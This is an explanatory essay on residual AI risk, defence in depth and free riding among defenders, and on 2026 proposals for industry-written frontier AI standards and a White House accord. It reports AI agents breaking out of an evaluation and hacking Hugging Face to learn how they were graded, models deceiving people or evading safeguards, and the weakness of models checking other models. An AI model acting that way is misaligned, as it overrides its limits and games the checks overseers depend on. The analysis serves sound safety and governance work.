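# Distributed defence, voluntary industry standards and the residual risk of advanced AI

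## What residual risk is and how separate defences reduce it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place. Every complex technology carries some. Aircraft makers, airlines, air traffic controllers, accident investigators and government inspectors together keep flying tolerably safe, but aircraft still crash occasionally. Nuclear power and computer networks depend on a similar range of institutions: companies that secure their own systems, industries that write their own standards, bodies that pass on warnings, and governments that can compel compliance. Advanced AI, meaning the general-purpose models that companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop, is acquiring similar institutions. A few older ideas from risk management and economics help explain how far these institutions could manage AI's dangers and how much risk would remain.

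### Risk before and after controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidance, distinguishes inherent risk from actual residual risk in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025). Inherent risk is the risk an organisation faces if management does nothing to change its severity, and actual residual risk is what remains after management has acted. An organisation should also have a target for the residual risk it is willing to accept, and the actual amount should not exceed that target. A control is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe.

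Exposure to a risk is its likelihood times its impact. In an invented example, a company with a 10% chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $5 million has an inherent exposure of $500,000 a year. If better passwords cut the chance to 2%, and encryption cuts the cost of a successful break-in to $2 million, the residual exposure is $40,000 a year, or 8% of the inherent exposure.

Controls act at different stages of an attack. For a database of customers' financial details, NIST suggests warning banners to deter intruders, login tokens to keep them out, monitoring of access logs to catch them, and encryption to make stolen files useless. Some controls exist only to make up for weaknesses in others. A control can also create a new risk, such as staff getting less done because they struggle with the new login.

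An organisation can respond to a risk in four ways. It can avoid the risk by giving up the activity and any income from it. It can reduce the risk with controls. It can transfer part of it, usually to an insurer, although a payout cannot restore customers' trust. Or it can accept the risk and monitor it. For example, a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable general-purpose models, might have a new model that could help people break into computers. The company could decline to release it, release it with filters and monitoring, insure itself against claims, or judge the risk tolerable and go ahead.

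Accepting residual risk makes sense for an organisation that bears its own losses, but with many AI risks the losses fall on others. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) gives the example of a terrorist using a model to develop a biological weapon, which would harm society at large and not the developer. A company that accepts such a risk does so on behalf of people it has not asked.

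### When one flaw defeats every layer

No control is perfect, so organisations use several together. Engineers call this defence in depth, and AI companies have adopted it. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining safeguards during training, at deployment and in later monitoring.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has to get past three controls, each of which misses 1 attack in 10. If the controls fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the next, the attacker gets past all three in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 1 in 1,000.

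Now give the controls a weakness in common. Perhaps they all rely on the same password system, or the same engineer misunderstood the same threat while designing each of them. Say this flaw defeats all three in 2% of attacks, and in the other 98% they fail independently as before. The share of attacks that get through is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098

or about 2.1%, some twenty times more. This is a common-cause failure: one event or flaw that defeats several protective measures at once.

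Adding layers barely reduces the risk from a shared flaw. A fourth control of the same quality lowers the share of attacks that get through from 2.10% to 2.01%, and a hundred more could not bring it below 2%. Halving the shared flaw instead would bring it down to 1.1%. Two controls with nothing in common would let through 1 attack in 100, fewer than any number of controls that share this flaw. Independence therefore matters more than the number of layers, but it is harder to check. Someone testing each control separately would find that it missed 11.8% of attacks instead of 10%, a difference that is easy to put down to chance.

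A low success rate per attack also does not protect against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In tests that the International AI Safety Report cites, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past AI models' safeguards about half the time.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to the techniques that researchers use to make AI systems behave as intended. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same conditions, the chance that all ten fail stays at one in ten, and nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai examine seven techniques and seven conditions in which a technique might fail,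 such as a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, or developers' unwillingness to accept worse performance for the sake of safety. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions, though not all. Their analysis is based on reasoning, not measurements. It suggests that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in different conditions from the others to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions.

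There are some measurements of whether different AI models make the same mistakes, which matters because developers increasingly use one model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as right wherever it shared the mistake.

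Exam questions are very different from attacks, and some of the agreement must come from wrong answers that would tempt anybody. Still, the results suggest that a checker from a different company is less independent than it seems, and perhaps becomes less so as models improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this concern to software. A reviewer normally catches what the programmer overlooked, and a tester catches what the reviewer missed. If similar models write, defend and test the code, a whole class of defects can pass through every stage.

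### Why separate actors protect too little

People and companies decide how much effort to put into each layer of defence, and each takes the others' effort into account. Two inspectors who check the same valve may each rely on the other to check it carefully. In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) showed that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable for this reason.

The same thing happens between organisations, and how badly depends on how their efforts combine. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applies three cases from the economist Jack Hirshleifer to computer security. A city defended by walls illustrates them. Its safety depends on total effort if the wall's strength is the sum of all the builders' work, on the weakest link if the enemy will come over at the lowest point, and on the best shot if there are several walls and only the highest counts.

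In Varian's model each member *i* of a group chooses an effort *x*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit, and gains *v*ᵢ if the system works. The member's expected payoff is

P(F) × *v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everybody's efforts, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. Each member weighs the cost against its own gain *v*ᵢ and leaves out the gain to everyone else. That omission is why they protect too little.

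When defence depends on total effort, the member with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the work and the others contribute nothing. That member does less than would be best for the group, and the shortfall grows with the group, because more people benefit from the work while the contributor's own incentive stays the same. The same happens in the best-shot case. A researcher who finds a vulnerability (a flaw in software that an attacker can use) and writes a patch for it protects everyone who installs the patch in time, so everyone else has a reason to wait for someone to do it.

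In the weakest-link case, nobody free rides, because a member that slacks lowers everyone's protection, including its own. But no member has a reason to do more than the least willing one, so that member sets the level of protection for the group. When costs differ, each newcomer raises the chance that protection is expensive for at least one member, and Varian finds that reliability falls as the group grows.

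This may be the case that matters for the gravest AI risks, because one disaster anywhere could be enough. Suppose six companies each have a 0.95 chance of avoiding a disaster over some period (the figure is again illustrative). If their failures are independent, the chance that all six avoid it is 0.95⁶, or 0.74, so a one-in-twenty risk at each company becomes a risk of about one in four for the public. If five of the six became flawless, the chance would rise only to 0.95, because the sixth company's risk would remain. If all six reduced their risk equally instead, each would have to cut its chance of disaster from 5% to about 0.85% for the group to reach 0.95.

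Correlation between companies has the opposite effect to correlation between layers. Six companies with identical weaknesses would tend to fail together or not at all, so it is more likely that none fails than if their weaknesses differed. But if one did fail, the others would probably fail too and be unable to help.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) applies the weakest-link case to networks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A single server offering tampered tools compromises every agent that connects to it. Good behaviour by the large companies is then not enough, and regulators who concentrate on those companies are focusing on the wrong targets.

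Organisations may also be discouraged from investing in their own defences when others might not invest in theirs. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) asked whether an airline would pay to screen luggage if other airlines might not. Screening removes the danger from the airline's own bags, but not from bags transferred from other carriers, which there is usually no time to inspect. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 travelled from Malta through Frankfurt to London, and nobody inspected it at either transfer.

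In their worked example there are two airlines. One that does not screen has a 0.2 chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane and a 0.1 chance of passing one to its neighbour. A bomb costs the victim 1,000 and screening costs 185. These probabilities are absurdly high, but they keep the sums easy. The expected cost to one airline is:

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
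|---|---|---|
| It screens | 185 | 285 |
| It does not screen | 200 | 280 |

Screening costs an airline less than not screening if the other airline also screens. If the other does not, screening costs more, because the airline pays for security and still carries the other's unscreened bags. The outcome is therefore stable if both screen or if neither does. If neither screens, each loses 280 instead of the 185 it would lose if both did, but neither can reduce its loss by screening alone.

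The problem is worse in computer networks, because a bomb explodes only once, while a virus that enters through one unprotected machine can infect all the others. With the same numbers in Kunreuther and Heal's formula for networks, protecting a machine is worth 180 to its owner when there is one unprotected neighbour, about 77 when there are nine, and about 1 when there are forty-nine. However little security costs, it isn't worth buying if the network of unprotected machines is large enough.

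*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that frontier AI will follow this pattern. One developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, for instance by turning the public against it, and competitors would bear most of the losses. Each developer therefore has a strong incentive to cut corners.

Institutions can alter these calculations. A common standard helps companies that would protect themselves if the others did to agree on a level of care. Members that share information about break-ins can warn one another, which is most useful when they all have the same flaw. A government can make neglect illegal or expensive for the member with the least reason to take care. Other dangerous industries have needed a similar push. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examined seven American security regimes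 in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Federal agencies set up some of these regimes and industry consortia set up others because they believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

### Harms that allow a second attempt

NIST advises organisations to study their past losses and adjust their controls. Much of the safety of older technologies came from doing this, but it requires people to survive a loss so that they can learn from it. When thieves steal a customer database, the company can fix the vulnerability, compensate the customers and tell other companies what happened. The harm is real but repairable, and companies are better defended against the next attack of the same sort.

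Other harms can happen only once. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) extended their earlier work to risks where a single event, such as a bankruptcy, is final and its likelihood depends on what others do. One trader in Singapore destroyed the British bank Barings, and better controls could not help Barings afterwards, though other banks could learn from its collapse. Whether a harm is repairable therefore depends on whose harm it is. The aviation industry, for example, can learn from a crash that is final for the passengers.

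After most accidents, a larger system survives and improves. Some people consider the remaining risk from advanced AI unacceptable because they fear that some accidents, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, might leave no such system intact.

A 1% yearly chance of a repairable disaster will probably shrink after the first occurrence, which exposes the flaw that the layers shared. If the disaster is irreparable, that correction comes too late, and a 1% yearly chance that nothing else reduces becomes a chance of about 39% over fifty years. The only lessons available before it happens come from near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

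## The case for many independent defenders

In distributed defence, many separate parties each secure their own systems, with no single authority in charge. Separate parties tend to spend too little on security, and most people who favour distributed defence for AI know this. They still prefer it because they think a central controller strong enough to fix the underspending would create worse problems.

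### Watchers who watch each other

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, compares the problem of advanced AI with the one that faced America's founders, who had to create an institution far more powerful than any individual out of people whose aims they could not trust. The founders divided power so that no part of the government could become a tyranny, rather than trying to design an ideal ruler, and accepted that government would be slower and less efficient as a result. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann call this "depessimizing", or ruling out the worst outcomes instead of looking for the best one.

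The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky feared that the first AI system to surpass humans might take over the world, and they wanted its designers to give it the right goals beforehand. Peterson and colleagues reply that such a system would be a benevolent dictator at best, and that its designers would first have to settle what humans really want, which philosophers have failed to do for thousands of years. They also argue that designers who could control the system well enough to choose its goals could stop it from taking over. The designers could then release many such systems, serving different owners, to keep one another in check.

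That last step is doubtful. A developer that can train a goal into one system may not be able to restrain thousands of systems that other people run. The correlated errors that Kim and colleagues measured also suggest that systems that share a flaw would be poor checks on each other.

Somebody would still have to watch for dangerous activity, and finding a small weapons laboratory would take monitoring on the scale of a surveillance state. Peterson and colleagues expect a government that watched everybody to abuse that power, and think that letting everybody watch everybody would destroy privacy. They prefer a network of automatic monitors that reveal nothing to any human unless an agreed tripwire goes off. The monitors would also watch one another and act immediately against any that malfunctioned.

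Thinthread is a partial precedent. William Binney started the system while he was a senior official at the US National Security Agency, and it kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. It ended just before the September 2001 attacks, and its eventual replacement lacked the encryption.

Once in place, the network of monitors would hold an effective monopoly of force, even though control of it would be decentralised. The paper also admits that whoever was first able to deploy such a system might strike before the others were ready, and it offers no simple answer to this problem.

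### Growing secure systems inside insecure ones

None of this works on computers that attackers can break into. Peterson and colleagues expect that even if the first very powerful AI system stayed confined, knowledge of how to build others would spread quickly. Only rules enforced by other computers would limit those systems. They therefore consider secure computing a precondition for safety from advanced AI.

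They think it is achievable, because most of the techniques date from the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can use only the files and functions it has been explicitly given. Their best example is seL4, an operating system core with a mathematical proof of its security. A proof holds however clever the attacker is, so software proved secure today should withstand far more intelligent attackers later. But the proof assumes that the hardware matches its design, and a manufacturer may have built in a trapdoor.

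The harder problem is replacing an insecure software ecosystem worth trillions of dollars. The proposed strategy is a "genetic takeover", an idea borrowed from biology. A secure system starts inside the existing one, doing work that does not compete with it. It has to run alongside the old software and be useful while that software still dominates. Once enough people use the new system, they move the rest of their work to it and the old one becomes obsolete. Personal computers displaced mainframes in roughly this way.

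Earthquake codes are their other model. Cities require owners to reinforce a building when they renovate it, rather than demolishing every unsafe building at once, and over time most buildings become safer.

The law makes owners reinforce their buildings against earthquakes, but the proposal includes no such requirement for software. Attackers, unlike earthquakes, can also get better at causing damage while owners delay.

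Peterson and colleagues themselves raise the most damaging objection, which is that secure techniques exist but hardly anyone adopts them. They say a security mechanism that costs even 3% more than an insecure alternative is very unlikely to spread. Large breaches do not help much, because frightened organisations respond by putting more effort into the methods they already use, which count as best practice. They avoid unfamiliar methods as too experimental for an emergency.

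The paper's explanation is that the software world is not yet "hostile enough". A small company can neglect security because attackers prefer bigger targets. By the time it becomes a target, it has enough money to manage its weaknesses without fixing them. Attack software that could find new vulnerabilities by itself would change this, since insecure systems of every size would fail early. It could also wreck much of the world's software before any replacement was ready.

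Their reply is to develop the replacements where attacks are already common, as in cryptocurrencies. Thieves attack these systems constantly, victims have no way to recover their losses, and weak programs fail early and visibly. If secure systems from that world spread widely enough before severe attacks reached everyone else, the takeover could succeed.

Their evidence for this is mixed. The basic protocols of Bitcoin and Ethereum held up, but thieves stole several hundred million dollars from Bitcoin exchanges and about $60 million from the DAO, an Ethereum program. Ethereum's community then created a new version of the system in which the DAO theft had never happened, which the authors call a terrible precedent. Computing on Ethereum also costs at least ten thousand times more than computing on the secure hardware they had dismissed as too expensive for anyone to adopt. The reply also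 depends on timing. By 2026, AI agents were breaking into real companies' systems, and most software still ran on the old foundations.

### Defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour many defenders, but they expect AI to be much less strange. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predict that AI will transform society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They recommend a policy of resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. The policy aims to make harm less severe when it happens, and less likely after a shock such as the theft of a powerful model or a sudden jump in what attackers can do.

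Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the capacity to act, through research on risks, technical expertise in government and transparency rules for developers. The third consists of more direct measures: early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and incentives for software developers to use AI in defence. They think these three groups would help however AI develops. The fourth would spread AI more widely, through competition, multiple regulators and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. They concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

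Several of these measures need a government to impose them. The objection is to concentrated control, not to regulation as such.

They argue that most defences against misuse belong "downstream" of the model, where an attacker would use its output. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password. The attacker might use a model to collect public information about the employee and then to write a persuasive message. Neither request is malicious in itself, and only the attacker's own code connects them. A model that refused to write such messages would be useless to honest marketers. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the email. These defences would also give some protection against an AI system that acted against its developer's intentions.

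This argument is convincing for phishing, because people have built filters in response to decades of attacks by humans. Defences against an engineered pathogen are less mature. Narayanan and Kapoor propose screening purchases of dangerous materials and equipment, but they note the long-standing argument that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics.

### Why restricting access might backfire

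Narayanan and Kapoor reject the alternative, nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Governments could do this with export controls, licences to build models, or a ban on open-weight releases. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such limits are enforceable, since the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They also think nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If a few models serve everybody, a vulnerability in one exposes every product that uses it, as worms in the 2000s exploited the near-universal use of Microsoft Windows. Only researchers at the few companies with these models would have the deep access that safety research needs. And a society that relied on restricting access to models would have few other defences in place when one leaked.

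Spreading AI among more parties reduces these common-cause failures. But if one failure anywhere would be enough for disaster, each extra party adds to the risk, however diverse the parties are.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in May 2026, that the capability will spread anyway. They point out that nuclear controls are at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, whereas AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They estimate that restrictions would delay the spread by a few months at most, and argue that governments should use that time to strengthen defences. A longer delay would require licensing, limits on open-weight models and perhaps controls on published research, all of which governments would have to tighten as the technology advanced. They do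 not object to every restriction. Voluntary testing before release, for instance, could give defenders time to prepare.

The following month, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all its customers, according to *Beyond Mythos*, a blog post by the security company Immersive Labs. A single point of control had suddenly cut off every defender that depended on those models. Supporters of central control could reply that a government would need exactly this power if a model were too dangerous.

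Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. They blame political sclerosis and the fact that restricting a few AI companies is easier to justify than changing society at large. Like secure software, the defences they propose would benefit everyone, but few are willing to build them.

### The accidents that would remain

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), of the policy research organisation RAND, tries to give countries a selfish reason to build many independent defenders. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and that leave little time to intervene. He thinks adding AI agents to such systems will make "normal AI accidents" a regular source of losses. Once those losses are subtracted, the country that gains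 most from AI may not be the one that develops it first.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings each of two countries benefits of 100 a year. The leader loses 98 of that to accidents and misuse, so it gains 2 a year. Its rival starts ten years later but loses 5% less, or 93.1, so it gains 6.9 a year. The rival's total gain overtakes the leader's about four years after the rival starts. If the leader lost only 50 a year, a rival with the same 5% advantage would take two hundred years to catch up. Resilience is therefore a strong competitive advantage only where accidents and misuse consume most of what AI produces. Jackson accepts that it matters less in futures where AI does less damage.

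Jackson compares accidents to fires and looks for firebreaks at every level. A household can keep some money in an account that its AI agent cannot touch. A company can cap the number of orders an agent places in an hour. A power company can keep manual controls, and a data centre can prepare to shut down one customer's system without cutting off the rest. Most of these measures work even if nobody knows whether a criminal, a foreign state or a faulty agent caused the trouble. But Jackson expects companies to have the same reason to skimp on protection as Kunreuther and Heal's airlines. He suggests collaboration among businesses, or regional or national leadership, so even these local measures need some coordination.

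Jackson accepts the residual risk of a stream of accidents, some costing billions of dollars but each too small to be a national catastrophe. He deliberately sets aside human extinction, without claiming it is impossible. A country can bear losing a power grid for a week if it can restore the grid and learn from the failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. In this scenario, an advanced AI system causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements later resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to test AI systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones,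 and to redesign those that misbehave.

The asteroid comparison is less comforting than it seems, because astronomers had seven years to measure the asteroid and a known method for doing so. Nobody knows whether research on misalignment will give an answer in time.

### How much time the defenders have

Distributed defence needs time, and its supporters make different assumptions about how much there will be. Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that a sudden leap to superhuman AI is more likely than a gradual rise. They also say a safety strategy should work whether such AI arrives early or late. Gradually replacing the world's software would hardly work if it arrived early.

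Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That gives regulators time to respond to accidents, but by their own account it does not slow attackers, who do not need to reorganise a company before using a new model. For misuse, the time available to defenders is closer to the gap between the best models and those anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put that gap at about three months in December 2026.

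The timeline of decades could also shorten. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, list an August essay that found early evidence, in two case studies, that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. At the current pace of AI progress, this finding needs rechecking every few months.

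Events in 2026 have already cast doubt on the expectation that misbehaving systems would fail harmlessly in testing. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe an evaluation that itself caused harm when hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how their work was being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan now present their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities, a noticeable shift from calling misalignment by far the most speculative risk.

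One of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 predictions also looks less likely to hold. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, and that controlling AI would be much easier if this was right. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But giving to charity is a mild sacrifice that people often make willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier experiment, so the prediction could still hold for more dangerous requests.

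## The case for standards written by the AI companies

A common standard would help Kunreuther and Heal's airlines, neither of which wants to be the only one screening luggage. Several leaders of frontier AI companies want the companies to write a common standard for their own industry. It would begin as a voluntary standard, a written requirement that companies adopt without being legally bound to.

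### What the companies know and how fast they can act

AI companies have technical knowledge that regulators and other outsiders may lack, as The National Law Review points out. If a government tried to prescribe every safeguard, its rules could soon become obsolete.

In *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington* (2026), Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues that companies can adapt their standards faster than the government can. Her main example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's partners use its Mythos model to find vulnerabilities. The partners had asked for strict confidentiality because they feared that publishing the findings would help attackers. By May 2026 Anthropic had decided that secrecy had become the greater danger, and it let partners share vulnerabilities, tools and fixes with regulators, the public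 and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Tews thinks a federal agency would still have been consulting on the change.

Glasswing is good evidence that a company can act quickly, but weaker evidence that companies write good rules, since the rule Anthropic corrected was its own. Anthropic probably gave up little by changing it. A safety standard matters most when it makes a company delay a profitable product, and the change to Glasswing didn't test that.

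Tews still wants the government involved, as a "fast-follow partner". The companies would continuously share information with officials, who would turn proven practices into standards, set minimum requirements to guard against the worst outcomes and keep the market open to competitors.

Supporters of industry standards also expect companies to follow rules they helped write, because the companies have already accepted those rules as workable. This is the least certain part of the case, since companies may have written rules that are easy to follow.

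### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and was then its chief executive, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold score. Any model scoring above the threshold would count as "frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not its parameters were public. Models scoring below it, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body would encourage frontier developers to publish technical details of their models, protect their own networks, vet key staff and fund enough safety research.

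Developers would then give the body each new model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to get round its safeguards. It would revise these tests perhaps every three months. It would write them in consultation with the companies at first, but later write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer.

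Only the first stage would be voluntary. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with a majority of independent members and hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He expected developers to take part because being tested would carry prestige. They also had a more practical motive, since Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its Mythos and Fable models after the June order against them, without any established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

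The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly expressed support, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with the direction but preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation. TechCentral also points out that Hassabis wants the tests to cover every frontier model but does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs.

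The timing of the tests leaves another gap. In October the UK government's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. A review in the last month before release would come too late to prevent harm during development.

### The brokers' regulator

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, the firms that buy and sell investments for customers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to set rules for its members and check that they follow them. Some of these bodies answer to a government regulator, as FINRA does to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency.

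US law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA. FINRA writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. An expelled firm generally cannot keep dealing with the public. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA itself and hears appeals from punished members. The industry therefore does the detailed work and pays for it, but these brokers cannot opt out and the government has authority over FINRA.

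FINRA has thousands of members, so it can expel one without endangering its budget. A body for frontier AI would have only a handful, and losing one could deprive it of much of its income and its access to some of the most capable models.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body before 12 September 2026, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

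Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to go ahead without government oversight. The group's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, as Stan explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

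*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language report by 李, gives a fuller account of the plan. It attributes the order's failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

The authority would have four functions:

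- supporting tests by outside organisations before a developer deploys a model
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- approving independent auditors

This would go further than the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group whose members have agreed to share some safety information.

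The authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, although some reports describe it as already operating. In September, OpenAI described work in progress, and The Information reported that the founders hoped to launch at the end of the year or early in 2027.

In September, the working group had still not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's testing body. Some members thought the centre had too few resources to test frontier models adequately. The group also had not decided who could join. It was considering well-known people for the leadership, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached all of them.

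The plan differs from FINRA in the features that give FINRA its power:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Participation | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary at first, then compulsory for frontier models in the US | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not set out |

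### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

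Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four commitments at length. Each company will:

1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, with particular attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
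3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator check the same things
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and ensure that the company acts on them

Because the first commitment covers training, the accord reaches some dangers that a test just before release would miss.

The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board committees should also review compliance by then, although the White House statement quoted by CNA says only that the companies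 "will aim to" hold these meetings. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord also has no penalties, and it puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance. The National Law Review notes that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, which tests to use or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may fill some of these gaps later.

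The Standards Authority could fill several of these gaps, but it may be set up too late for the first audits. The companies have to hire auditors by the end of December, and the body that would approve auditors may not exist until 2027. Each company will therefore choose its own auditor, and two companies could both report successful audits after very different tests.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* argues that the four commitments go little further than what the companies had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, had recently said they would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. It says the regular meetings could matter more. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei has said that companies would need a narrow government waiver to discuss slowing down together. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI of illegally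 agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The accord may reassure companies that they can discuss safety, but it is unclear whether it would protect them in court. Without that protection, an industry body would face legal risk if it organised the slowdown that Hassabis has in mind.

### Companies as judges of their own products

One objection to standards written by the companies is that they profit from the models they would be judging. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. An auditor that depends on a company for its fees has a reason to be lenient, and engineers who help write a test will know how to pass it.

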